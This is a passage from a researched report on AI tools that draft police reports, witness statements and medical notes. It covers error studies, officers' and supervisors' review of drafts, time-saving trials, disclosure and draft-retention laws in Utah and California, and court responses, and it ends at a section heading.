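*One note in three* (2026) examined notes that three commercial scribes wrote from the same consultations. Of 565 notes, 177 (31.3 per cent) contained at least one verified failure. The rates for the three products were 21.3, 40.4 and 42.3 per cent. The product with the lowest rate wrote two notes for each consultation, half the total, which lowered the combined rate. Weighting the products equally gives an average of about 35 per cent.

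The researchers found 618 failures, concentrated in a minority of notes. The faulty notes averaged about 3.5 failures each, and one had 18. Most of the notes came from two public collections of acted consultations, so the rates in real clinics could be higher or lower. Clinicians can also correct a draft before signing it. These figures should not be applied to ADA, but they show that commercial products in use in 2026 still made errors in a substantial share of records.

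Some of the errors confuse who said what. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reports clinicians' complaints that the software's notes attributed a caregiver's statements to the patient, or the reverse, and mixed up pronouns. Suppose a daughter says that her father has stopped taking his tablets, and the note records this as the father's own admission. The information may be correct, but the doctor loses a reason to ask him about it. In a witness statement, the same mistake would present hearsay as first-hand evidence. The complaints do not establish an error rate, because clinicians chose what to report and a language model grouped their comments into themes.

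A clinician can recognise a wrong blood pressure in a note because she examined the patient, but only the patient knows what the pain felt like. She will therefore find it harder to catch errors in the patient's history than in her own findings, just as the Hertfordshire officers could not know first-hand what had happened in a victim's home. Rickman's result suggests that clinical summaries could also differ by sex, but it comes from care records and does not establish how large the difference would be in notes from these scribes. Error rates by dialect would also need separate testing.

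### A phrase the witness never used

Suppose a frightened woman tells an officer by video that her partner was "always watching, always there", and the software drafting her statement calls his behaviour "insidious". She reads the statement quickly because he will be home soon, recognises the events, and signs it. A year later, a defence barrister asks her what "insidious" means and whether she chose the word.

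If she claims the word as her own, the barrister may be able to play the recording and show that she is wrong. If she denies it, the barrister can ask why she signed the statement and which other parts are not hers. Either answer could damage her credibility, although the word changed no facts. Her signature is good evidence that she accepted the general account as true but poor evidence that she chose each word.

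Officers also write statements containing phrases the witnesses never used, so this problem is not new. But as with "furtive movements", an officer can explain in court a word she chose, but not one she only failed to remove from a draft.

A changed fact would be more serious. If she testifies that he knocked the phone from her hand, but her statement records that he took it and ended the call, the barrister can use the contradiction. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, a court can treat an earlier inconsistent statement as evidence of what happened, so a model's mistake could count against her testimony. She might also reread the statement before the trial and come to remember him taking the phone, in which case her testimony would match the statement and nobody would discover the error.

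Excusing every mismatch would be unfair to the defendant, because a witness who had changed her story could blame the software, perhaps sincerely, and the defence would lose an important way to test her account. The fairest approach is to compare the statement with the recording of her original interview. If she said "knocked", the contradiction came from the draft and should not count against her. If she said "took", the barrister is entitled to press her on it.

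Witnesses can also bring AI into their evidence. In *R v FGD*, another 2026 case, the complainant in a rape trial used an AI tool to summarise what they remembered and to suggest answers to likely questions from the defence. The Court of Appeal held that this was impermissible coaching, according to Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach*. But Law Gazette reports that the court overturned the trial judge's decision to halt the case, so coaching of this kind does not always rule out a fair trial. The court knew what the tool had offered the complainant. Without the recording, though, a court could not find out what the software added to the statement containing "insidious", and the woman who signed it may not know.

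## Whether officers and supervisors catch what the draft changes

In the invented case of the statement containing "insidious", an officer and a witness both read the draft, and neither removed the word. Most policies on drafting software depend on this kind of check. With a police report, the officer edits and signs the draft, and a supervisor then approves it or sends it back.

The officer in the night stop would have to notice that nobody saw the driver's hand go to the console, that the draft leaves out details such as where she was looking when he leaned, and that "then" and "for officer safety" make a confused few seconds sound orderly. She would also need time to correct the draft and a reason to do so, even though each of these changes makes her use of force easier to defend.

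Her supervisor was not there. He can see that a paragraph is muddled or that the report gives no grounds for a search, but he can't know that the model invented the console unless he compares the report with the footage.

### Checking a text and remembering an event

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, an RTI International podcast episode, former deputy police chief Christian Quinn gives the example of people who follow a navigation app the wrong way even though they suspect the mistake. He expects officers to check drafts carefully while the software is new and to become complacent once they are used to it.

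Checking would be difficult even without this bias. An officer who writes from memory has to recall what happened, while an officer with a draft only has to decide whether each sentence is wrong. If she has no clear memory of the driver's hand, nothing she remembers will contradict the sentence about the console, so she will probably leave it in. If the draft omits something, no sentence will prompt her to remember it.

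*Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) describes an Oklahoma City police sergeant who called a draft "100% accurate" although it included a fact he did not remember hearing. The fact may well have been true, but he could not have confirmed it from memory.

Ian Adams, the criminologist who criticised the Chicago agent's use of ChatGPT, argues in the podcast that writing is a form of thinking. He expects sergeants to remember reports they wrote a year ago better than reports they only read. (A different Adams led the Sydney experiment with the virtual-reality headset.)

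The Carnegie Mellon project tested experienced police officers on prewritten reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, the officers missed many of these problems, including some that could matter in court, such as a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The memo does not give error rates or describe what the officers could check the reports against. Nobody had trained them to edit AI text, and they may have been less careful in a university exercise than with their own reports.

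Calder and colleagues point out that people leave things out of records even without software, and that using an automated tool may prompt them to look harder for omissions. An officer who distrusts the software might read its draft more critically than her own work.

### A blind test with 92 supervisors

Adams and colleagues reported the best test of the supervisor's check in May 2026. They recruited 92 reviewers from American police departments, all sergeants or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of almost 22 years. The reviewers rated 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing that officers had used Draft One for 20 of them. They gave 354 ratings, or between four and five per report on average.

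The reviewers' guesses about which reports involved AI were no better than a coin flip, and they found no difference in overall quality. But they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams, whom the ACLU quotes, estimates that using the software moved a report from roughly the 50th percentile to the 36th on perceived accuracy. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the standardised effect is:

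d = Φ⁻¹(0.50) − Φ⁻¹(0.36) ≈ 0 − (−0.36) = 0.36

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into a number of standard deviations above or below the average. A difference of 0.36 is fairly small. If one report of each kind were picked at random, the AI-assisted report would have the higher accuracy rating about 40 per cent of the time.

The estimate is also imprecise. With a p-value of 0.038, the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.7. Accuracy was also only one of six qualities tested. If the software affected none of them, six independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 21 per cent of the time (1 − 0.962⁶). Adams and colleagues note that all six estimates were worse for the AI-assisted reports, which would rarely happen by chance if the six were independent (p = 0.031). The six probably aren't independent, because a reviewer who dislikes a report is likely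 to mark it down on several qualities.

A more basic limit is that the reviewers rated how accurate the reports seemed and did not check them against recordings. They may have marked a report down because it was vague or lacked the officer's observations. The study therefore does not show that the AI-assisted reports contained more false statements. The reviewers also could not identify the AI writing, so the ACLU reads the study generously when it concludes that polished AI writing does not fool experienced police managers.

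The reviewers approved about 22 per cent of the reports in each group and would have sent back the rest, so they were not approving reports automatically. They had doubts about the AI-assisted reports and rated them as less complete, as one would expect of drafts made from sound alone, but they did not reject them more often. With only about 90 ratings of AI-assisted reports, the study could have missed a difference in approval rates of around ten percentage points.

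Supervisors also seemed to miss a change in style. Computer analysis found that the AI-assisted reports used more complex language and were harder to read, but the supervisors' ratings did not reflect these differences. A juror could find a more formal report harder to understand, even though it may not bother a sergeant.

Supervisors who know about the software may judge reports more favorably. Boehme, Adams and colleagues surveyed officers and supervisors in Manchester, New Hampshire, after an earlier trial there (*Writing at the speed of hype*, 2025). The supervisors thought reports had noticeably improved in quality and completeness. The blind reviewers saw no such improvement, so the Manchester supervisors may have been responding partly to what they expected of the new tool.

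The 24 experts in the vendor's quality study, which Kulkarni and colleagues also reported, were not asked to rate accuracy. Yet Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* states that careful calibration "ensures that the generated narratives remain factual and reliable".

Axon measured one aspect of tone by counting how often reports described suspects with very active words such as "run", rather than "walk" or "sit". The adjusted figure was 1.9 for officers writing alone and 0.76 for Draft One (p = 0.007). Axon suggests that milder wording may better respect the presumption of innocence. That is reasonable when officers exaggerate, but milder wording is inaccurate if it says a suspect walked when he ran.

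### Whether reviewing takes as long as writing

In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) report the first randomised trial of Draft One's effect on writing speed, which they ran with Manchester's police department. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use the software and 43 to write as usual. They registered their analysis in advance and used the records system to measure the time between an officer opening a report and submitting it. The study later appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Criminology*.

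| Reports included | Average without software | Change with software | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | −30 minutes | −107 to +48 |
| Under four hours (732) | 51 minutes | +2 minutes | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour (496) | 30 minutes | +0.4 minutes | −3 to +4 |

The registered analysis, in the top row, shows very little by itself because some reports stayed open for a very long time, perhaps while officers answered other calls, and these make the average unstable. The other rows are more informative, as is an analysis on a logarithmic scale, which gives extreme times less weight. The logarithmic analysis estimated that reports took about 2 per cent less time with the software, with a plausible range from 20 per cent faster to 20 per cent slower. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant time saving. The software may have saved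 a few minutes, but these results rule out a saving close to the 82 per cent Axon was advertising.

Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who worked on the trial, gave two likely reasons in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*. Officers spent time verifying and correcting the drafts, and they still had to enter data the software could not handle. A report can require a separate entry for every witness and piece of property. Many officers also use templates for routine incidents, so they may not have been starting from a blank page.

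Even so, 48 per cent of the officers who had used Draft One told Boehme and colleagues that it saved them time. Barter thinks the work felt faster because there was "a lot less thinking to do". Officers may welcome that at the end of a shift, but the thinking they skip could include the effort of remembering.

Manchester did not buy the software. In the podcast, Adams says the quote for Draft One alone came to about 11 per cent of what the department had left after paying its staff.

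Anchorage's police department reached a similar decision after a free 90-day trial that ended in November 2024. Its deputy chief, Gina Burington, told a city committee that the department had hoped to save significant time but did not, according to *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (Early, 2024). Reviewing the drafts took up much of the time officers saved on writing, and officers had to add anything they had seen but not said aloud. Burington did not rule out trying again as the technology improves.

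In Hertfordshire, the witness-statement software ADA seemed to make the work slower. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird calculated that each incident took an extra 18.5 minutes. This average hides a large difference between types of call. When a call led to an investigation, the video call took 6 minutes longer and the paperwork 48 minutes longer. For calls that did not involve a crime, the increases were 2 and 12 minutes. The overall figure fits a mix in which about 11 per cent of calls led to an investigation:

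0.11 × (6 + 48) + 0.89 × (2 + 12) ≈ 18.4 minutes

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird estimated that ADA would add between 43 and 67 minutes of work per shift at the usual number of incidents. They warned that there were too few ADA cases for firm conclusions, and cases had not been randomly assigned to the software. The officers were also testing an unfinished product. Longer calls might be a good sign if officers were taking more care to get a full account. An officer with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings, while experienced writers tended to save less time because they spent longer correcting drafts.

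### The basis for claims of large savings

Vendors and many police departments report much better results. Daily Press found that Axon was still advertising in October 2026 that Draft One could halve report-writing time. Axon (2025) gives several examples in a list of customer results, and KQED reported more detail on two of them.

| Source of the claim | Reported saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Collins | 82% | Officers' own estimates |
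| Fort Collins | 67% in Axon's list | KQED reports averages of 8 minutes with the software and 23 without |
| Leon County | 61% | Average fell from 24.6 to 9.46 minutes in a 90-day trial |
| Campbell | 50% in Axon's list | Officers told the department they had saved about 50 hours in the first month |
| Boulder | 30 minutes per report | Figure for 26 officers, with no method given |
| Axon, across its customers | 22 minutes per report | 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports |

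The figures based on officers' estimates are weak evidence, because nearly half of the Manchester officers also believed they had saved time. The departments that compared average times may have compared different kinds of reports. Suppose simple reports take 15 minutes by hand and complicated ones take 45, and officers use the software only for simple ones. Even if the software saves no time, the department will find that reports written with it take a third as long as the others. Random assignment is meant to prevent this. The departments may also have timed only the narrative, while the Manchester trial timed the whole report.

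Fresno's officers write more than 90,000 reports a year, and Police1 reported that neither the department nor Axon had provided proof that the software saved time.

No newer randomised trial seems to have tested whether AI drafting saves police time. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing*, a British study with Greater Manchester Police and British Transport Police, was due to finish in March 2026, but its results do not appear to be public. According to Techdirt, officers in Lafayette, Indiana, complained in emails that another Axon product, Form One, made a 30-second form take three minutes. Axon replied that the officers had early access to an unfinished tool. In medicine, a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues, which Adams cites, found that AI scribes saved clinicians about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments.

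The Manchester and Anchorage results date from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. Better drafts should need fewer corrections, so a new trial could well find that they save time. But replaying a recording would still take an officer just as long.

### Placeholders and planted errors

Draft One deliberately inserts placeholders and absurd sentences into its drafts, which should make officers read more carefully. But no published experiment seems to show whether either feature helps them find real errors.

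A sample draft in Axon's quality study describes a driver who gets a warning for speeding near a school, and it contains seven placeholders. One is for how the officer measured the speed, which is useful because the stop may depend on it. Another is for the condition of the driver's licence, "or any anomalies". If most placeholders are like the one about the licence, officers may get used to deleting them without thinking. Placeholders also mark only the gaps the model has identified, so they don't alert the officer to a false sentence that looks finished.

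Another weakness of the planted sentences is that they can be too easy to spot. An officer who deletes one about highly trained squirrels has shown only that she read that sentence or scanned the page for something silly. The frog in the report that Axios publicised was just as easy to catch. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that planted errors may not work well if they differ from the errors AI tends to make, though it says this would need testing.

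Suppose officers catch 95 per cent of absurd sentences but only 40 per cent of plausible errors. A department that tracked only the absurd sentences would conclude that its officers were reading carefully, even though they missed most of the plausible errors. To measure how often officers catch plausible errors, it would have to plant some, such as a sentence that puts a hand in the console or an order a moment too early.

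But planting believable errors in live reports is risky. An officer who missed one could sign a false report unless the software removed the error first. She might also come to remember the error as fact, since looking for errors only partly protected the volunteers in Spearing and colleagues' study. So realistic errors seem better suited to training exercises with staged incidents than to drafts about real people.

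Software safeguards can also fail. Records that EFF obtained and Techdirt republished show that Axon told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had at least three times let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts. EFF also found in 2025 that Draft One did not save its original drafts, so a department could not count the errors its officers had caught.

### When careful review cancels the saving

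The time an officer saves on the narrative is:

time saved = time to write it by hand − (time to read the draft + time to replay the recording + time to correct the draft)

Suppose the officer in the night stop would need 20 minutes to write her account by hand, and the recording lasts ten minutes. If she reads the draft in two minutes, replays the whole recording and spends four minutes on corrections, she saves four minutes. If she skips the replay and spends only one minute on corrections, she saves 17. A department that measured only time saved would rate the second review as better.

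Fox News reported that a deputy in Pima County, Arizona, said Draft One could cut the time he spends writing a report from 30 minutes to five, with most of the five spent on "quick changes". Five minutes may be enough to review a short, simple encounter, but it is not enough to replay a ten-minute stop at normal speed.

A more accurate model could make this problem worse. If one draft in 50 contained a serious error, an officer who replayed a ten-minute recording for each draft would spend more than eight hours for every error she found. She could reasonably think that any one check was a waste of time. Fresno's officers write 90,000 reports a year, and if the department used the software for all of them, 1,800 drafts would contain a serious error at that rate.

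Supervisors also have limited time. Boulder's police tried comparing AI-generated reports with video in a monthly audit, which could catch errors that a sergeant can't see in the text. But paying people to watch the footage would offset some of the savings from faster writing. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected a second round of checks to appear in Hertfordshire before files went to prosecutors. They also worried that if drafting became faster, managers would expect officers to handle more incidents, leaving less time to check each statement.

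## Disclosure, retained drafts and audit trails

When an officer and her supervisor both miss an error, a defence lawyer or a judge may still find it, but only if the department kept enough material to check the report against. Rules for machine-drafted reports mostly combine four duties: to disclose that AI was used, to certify that the officer reviewed the text, to keep the first draft, and to log who used the software and on which recording.

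### What each duty makes possible

Suppose the signed report on the night stop contains the sentence "The driver reached toward the centre console." Without any of these duties, the driver's lawyer will assume that the officer chose those words from memory. A label gives the lawyer a reason to ask where the sentence came from and to request any records of how the officer made the report. The label doesn't show whether the mention of the console came from the model, the officer's notes or her editing.

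A certification makes the officer responsible for what the report says. If she has signed a statement that the facts are correct, she can't easily blame the software for an error, and her department can discipline her if she signed carelessly. But the signature is poor evidence of how she checked the draft, since she may have replayed the recording or only skimmed the text.

Having the first draft lets the lawyer compare it with the signed report. If the draft had only "I said that he was reaching", somebody added the console later, and if it included the driver's remark about his licence but the signed report does not, somebody removed the remark. The lawyer could find the remark on the recording, but the draft would show that the officer had it in front of her when she prepared the report.

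If a log shows that an officer's report drew on her partner's footage, the lawyer can request that footage and check which of the officer's first-person statements came from it. A department can also use logs to find other reports affected by a software fault.

### The laws in Utah and California

Utah acted first. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (SB 180, 2025) took effect on 7 May 2025 and requires every police agency to have a policy that lists the generative AI tools its employees may use and the tasks they may use them for. Any police report or other law enforcement record created wholly or partly with generative AI must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have read it and reviewed it for accuracy. Agencies can choose the wording of the disclaimer and need not name the product, keep a draft or log anything. The only sanction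 in the statute is possible discipline by the head of the agency.

California's SB 524 imposes all four duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as Penal Code section 13663. Agencies must have a policy requiring each AI-assisted report to name every AI program used and to include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The notice can go on each page or in the body of the report. The officer must also sign to verify that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct, which is a stronger promise than Utah's certification of review.

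The agency must keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The audit trail must identify who used the AI and which video or audio, if any, went into the report. Vendors may not sell or share the information they process, but they may use it to fix faults, reduce bias and improve their systems.

Another clause provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. This seems fair, since a lawyer should not be able to present the model's words as the officer's earlier testimony. The clause does not appear to stop the lawyer from asking why the officer changed those words.

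The definitions leave some gaps. California's section applies to systems that draft narratives from body-worn or vehicle cameras, and to systems that turn an officer's dictated report into an AI-enhanced narrative. An officer who types a few facts into a public chatbot fits neither description well, though a court might include her under the broad general definition of artificial intelligence in the same clause. Utah's law plainly covers her, and could also cover a witness statement as an "other law enforcement record". California defines an "official report" as one that a member of the agency signs.

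California's definition of "first draft" as the initial text produced solely by AI creates a more practical problem. Suppose the officer generates a draft about the night stop, adds a note that the driver seemed hostile, and generates a second draft, which she edits and signs. The agency has to keep the first draft but not the second, even though her report is based on the second. The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) that Senator Jesse Arreguín introduced that February would have required agencies to keep all drafts.

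The required audit trail also need not include the officer's notes, the instructions to the model, the model's version, or the time of any edit. So an agency can comply fully and still be unable to explain how the word "console" got into a report.

| Duty | Utah, SB 180 | California, SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Say that AI was used | Yes, in any wording | Yes, in fixed wording, with every program named |
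| Certify review | Read and reviewed for accuracy | Reviewed, and facts true and correct |
| Keep the draft | No | First draft only |
| Log its use | No | User and source footage only |
| Penalty in the statute | Possible discipline by the agency | None |

Neither statute specifies what a judge should do when a label or a draft is missing. A defence lawyer can raise the breach but will have to argue for a remedy under other law.

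The California Assembly's analysis lists the group Oakland Privacy and Los Angeles County's supervisors as supporters of the bill, and associations of police chiefs and peace officers as opponents. Kate Chatfield, the head of the state's public defenders' association, argued in the California Senate press release on the signing that "due process requires transparency."

### States without a rule

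SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), which draws on an August story in Cowboy State Daily, reports that police departments in Casper, Evanston and Sheridan, Wyoming, were testing AI for writing reports and examining evidence. The state had no specific rules for such software, and no Wyoming law required the departments to label the reports or keep the original draft after an officer edited it.

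Gay Woodhouse, a former state attorney general, told the newspaper that it would be "awful to lose a case" over an undisclosed use of AI. That could happen even without a state law on AI. *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, requires prosecutors throughout the United States to give the defence material evidence that favours the defendant. If an officer deleted the driver's explanation from a draft, the original draft could qualify. But prosecutors cannot hand over a draft that nobody kept, and they will not ask for one if they don't know that software was involved.

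The second substitute of SB 205, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have gone further by making agencies publish their AI policies and list the safeguards each product offers, such as minimum editing requirements, planted errors and limits on the types of crime it can be used for. Agencies would also have had to state whether they required each safeguard, left it unused or let employees turn it off. A defence lawyer could have learned from a website that an officer's department had switched off the editing requirement.

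The substitute also provided that an agency's failure to comply would not keep the resulting evidence out of court. This version is dated 26 February, the day after the Senate passed the bill 28–0. The legislation tracker FastDemocracy (2026) lists no passage by the House, which returned the bill to the Senate on 6 March.

### What Draft One stored in 2025

California's requirement to keep the first draft conflicted with the design of the best-known product, Axon's Draft One. In July 2025, while the bill was still before the legislature, EFF published an investigation based on public records, user manuals and Axon's marketing. It found that the software did not save its first draft or any later version. Officers whose departments used another company's records system copied the text across, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. If an officer had generated several drafts,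 nobody could check afterwards whether the software had interpreted the same audio differently.

Axon deliberately designed its report-writing software not to keep the drafts it generates. At a roundtable for police customers, a product manager explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for departments and prosecutors' offices. Another employee added that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report she types in a word processor.

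The comparison with a word processor is reasonable for the officer's own edits but less so for the first draft, which she did not write. If she types "reached" and changes it to "leaned", few people would expect the department to keep both. But as EFF argued, the software's text and the officer's edited version are better understood as two records from two sources. Axon's reason is also hard to reconcile with a fair trial, because the "headache" it wants to avoid is that somebody might be entitled to see the draft.

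According to EFF, the logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed a setting, but not what the draft contained. Departments also could not export a list of all reports written with the software, so an auditor might have to open the logs of hundreds of officers one at a time to find them.

Disclosure labels made AI-assisted reports much easier to find. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, put a disclosure at the bottom of every AI-assisted report, so it could search for the words "draft one", and it found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, did not require the wording and told EFF that they could not make such a list. Ferguson cites an investigative news report that Lafayette and Fort Collins, Colorado, had intentionally turned off the default disclosure.

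Axon itself could identify the AI-drafted reports. When a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their AI-drafted reports in 2024, an Axon representative first said that the software had no filter for them. The company then exported the data from its internal tracking and later gave the department code to do the same.

### What Axon has changed

Axon (2025) announced in a third-quarter newsletter that departments could run their own usage reports, which show how many drafts each user has generated and how many reports they have submitted or copied. In July 2026, Axon (2026) introduced a single page that gathers audit events from several of its products. These changes should make it easier for an auditor to find out who used Draft One, but as Axon describes them, neither adds the text of a draft to the log.

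What has happened to the drafts is less clear. Axon said in June 2025 that, to analyse officers' edits, it compares each draft with the final report and stores the results (Axon, 2025). In an undated document about learning a department's preferred style from such comparisons, Axon promises to delete the working copies within six hours and says that the original drafts "remain unchanged in their source systems".

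This seems to contradict the product manager's account that an unsaved draft was gone once the officer closed the window. Axon may have changed its storage, or it may keep drafts only for agencies that take part in these programmes, which they can leave. Even if the drafts exist in Axon's systems, a California department has to be able to find the right one years later. After Newsom signed the law, EFF concluded that either Axon would have to change the product or departments would have to save the drafts themselves. A department can easily check whether it has access to old drafts by trying to retrieve the first draft of a report from six months ago.

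Draft One does not keep the officer's notes, which leaves a separate gap in the record. According to Axon's user guide, the audit trail shows only that the officer provided some. California's law does not require agencies to keep the notes either, although the model incorporates them into the draft that the agency must preserve.

### A label before a judge

In November 2026, a label affected the outcome of a hearing in Phoenix. A state trooper had stopped a driver shortly after midnight on 29 October for allegedly driving 100 miles an hour on Interstate 10. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the trooper reported a smell of alcohol, several open containers and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. Those facts would normally be more than enough for probable cause.

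*Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes a trooper's report that ended with a note disclosing the use of an AI tool called Truleo. According to the note, the content reflected the officer's own observations and all facts came solely from the officer's account. Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel was still "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations, in whole or in part, so he could not determine probable cause. He released the driver but left open the possibility that the case would continue.

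The label gave Fenzel reason to doubt the report, but he could not tell from it whether the trooper had typed "smell of alcohol" or the software had added it as a usual feature of a drink-driving arrest. With the first draft and the trooper's notes, he could have checked. The trooper could also have answered the question in a sentence of sworn testimony, which might have been the quickest solution.

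A lawyer for the state's Department of Public Safety told ABC News that department policy made the trooper the author and required the trooper to check each draft against the body-camera footage and other available evidence. A supervisor also had to review the report. If the trooper followed this policy, the report may well have been accurate, but Fenzel needed to know whether the trooper had followed it, and the policy alone couldn't establish that.

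A second case before Fenzel shows that disclosing AI use does not necessarily invalidate a report. Police in Gilbert, a suburb of Phoenix, arrested a woman on 12 November after a family dispute in which she allegedly held a knife in front of someone's face. Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that the officer disclosed using Draft One. Fenzel rejected the felony charge because the narrative itself gave too little reason to believe the alleged victim feared imminent injury. He found probable cause for the two misdemeanours but called the weight of the evidence "limited" because the report did not explain how much AI had contributed.

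Fenzel therefore let charges proceed on one labelled report and not on the other, and neither ruling binds other courts. Together, the rulings suggest that honest labelling may make a court more likely to reject a report. If the trooper in the speeding case had left out the note, Fenzel would have had no reason to ask who wrote the report. Departments that can choose whether to label reports may make the mistake of turning the label off. Courts could avoid this by asking officers to explain how they wrote a report before rejecting it, and by treating undisclosed AI use as more serious than disclosed use.

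### How prosecutors have responded

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, responded by emailing police agencies a template for disclosing AI use. Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, reported that a local television station had obtained the email. Focal News dates it to 10 November, two days before the Gilbert arrest, so that case cannot have prompted it. The office admitted that it did not know exactly what judges expected. Under its suggested wording, the officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid", limited to grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that all the factual information came from the officer's own investigation.

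A statement that AI only helped with the writing could be true when an officer types a full account and asks software to tidy it. It would be misleading for a typical Draft One report, because the model writes the first version of the facts. In the night stop, the officer would be signing that statement even though the model had invented the sentence about the console. If the draft survived, a defence lawyer could use it to show that her disclosure was false, which might hurt her more than the original error.

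The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, went further and refused all AI-assisted narratives. In a memo quoted by EFF, the office expressed "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now" but hoped that such reports would become reliable. The prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, has been milder, advising police to "be cautious" (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, asked for disclosure before state law required it, but EFF found that police in Campbell started using Draft One before Axon had finished the disclosure feature.

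A refusal like King County's can be more effective than a statute with no penalty, since police gain nothing from software whose reports the prosecutor will not accept. But it still depends on disclosure, because the experienced supervisors in Adams's blind test could not tell which reports involved AI, and prosecutors would probably do no better. Police can also paste a draft into another records system, and Ferguson notes that some chiefs did not know which of their own reports had started as AI drafts.

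### Rules of evidence and English disclosure law

A proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence would probably not help much. In August 2025, the committee that oversees rules for the US federal courts published a draft Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for public comment. It would require machine output offered without an expert witness to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony, if the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person. On the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

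Rule 707 would mostly not apply to a signed police report. At trial, a prosecutor would normally call the officer to describe what she saw, which is not expert testimony. The rule on hearsay in public records generally prevents prosecutors from using her report instead. Most federal rules of evidence also don't apply to arrest warrants, bail, preliminary hearings, sentencing or the revocation of probation, where courts rely heavily on reports. State courts, which hear most criminal cases, have their own rules. Rule 707 might matter if a prosecutor offered a machine's unsigned summary of a recording as evidence in itself.

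Police in England and Wales must already keep some drafts, whether a person or software wrote them. The code of practice for the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires them to keep draft witness statements whose content differs from the final version. They must also list relevant material that the prosecution does not plan to use, and the prosecutor must disclose anything on the list that might reasonably undermine the prosecution's case or help the defence.

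This duty should cover many of the changes made in the Hertfordshire trial of ADA. Suppose the software wrote that a man took a victim's phone and disconnected the call, and the victim corrected this to say he knocked the phone out of her hand. The police would have to keep the original draft, and the defence might be entitled to see it. The duty does not depend on a definition of AI, so it would also apply to a draft from a public chatbot. But it works only if the officer realises that the chatbot's text is a draft statement and saves it.

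The duty also adds work, because each interview could leave a recording, a transcript and one or more drafts, which somebody has to describe and list if they are relevant. ADA already added the most paperwork to calls that led to an investigation. Software could generate the list, but a person would still have to judge which items might help the defence.

### What a kept draft can show

A disclosure label can be useful even if nobody reads it, because auditors can search for the reports that carry it, as Palm Beach's search shows. Critics are right, however, that labels will make poor warnings once they become boilerplate. California's fixed sentence will be the same on a report that a model wrote entirely and on one in which it wrote a single paragraph. If a department uses the software for nearly everything, readers will soon ignore the sentence. A label would be more useful if it also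 included the names of the recordings and whether the officer had supplied notes.

A rule that preserves drafts but not the officer's notes can mislead a court in either direction. Suppose an officer saw the driver's hand go to the console and typed this in her notes, which Draft One reworked into its first draft and then discarded. A lawyer who compares that draft with the signed report will find the console in both and may suggest to the jury that the software invented it. The officer can answer that it came from her notes, but the audit trail will confirm only that she wrote some. A dishonest officer could give the same answer about a console that the model had invented. Keeping the notes would settle both cases.

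A drawback of keeping drafts is that a careful officer leaves more material for cross-examination than a careless one. If she makes 30 corrections, a lawyer can go through them one by one and ask what else she missed, whereas an officer who makes none can only be asked whether she read the draft at all. Some officers may conclude that it is safer to leave a draft alone. Judges can limit unfair questioning, and prosecutors can point out that corrections are a sign of care. Without the drafts, the defence cannot discover that an officer removed something important.

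The draft is also much better evidence about what she changed than about what she remembered. Suppose the draft states that the driver reached toward the console, and she leaves the sentence alone. Say that 95 per cent of officers who remember seeing the reach would leave it, and so would 80 per cent of those who have no memory of the hand. The weight of the unchanged sentence as evidence that she remembers a reach is then:

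P(unchanged | remembers) / P(unchanged | does not remember) = 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2

That ratio is close to one, so the sentence is almost no evidence that she remembers the reach. Suppose instead that the draft mentions only her shout, and she adds the reach toward the console herself. If half of the officers who remember the reach would add it, and only 5 per cent of those who don't, the ratio is ten. If 25 per cent of officers with no such memory would add it to justify handcuffing the driver, the ratio falls to two. These numbers are invented, but the ratio for a sentence already in the draft will stay low whenever officers rarely change plausible sentences, and the Carnegie Mellon exercise with experienced officers suggests that they rarely do.

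A lawyer with a perfect archive of drafts would therefore learn most from the officer's additions and deletions. If the officer read the sentence about the console, found it plausible and came to believe it, the draft and the signed report would match exactly. The archive would show that the software wrote the sentence first, but not whether the officer had seen the hand herself. The lawyer would need something the officer said or wrote before opening the draft to establish that.

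## Design and testing rules that could protect the record

A department can get that earlier evidence by having the officer give her own account before the software shows her anything. Other rules would change what the software produces, or forbid its use for some or all incidents. Researchers have tested hardly any of these rules on police drafts, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments.

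### An account before the draft

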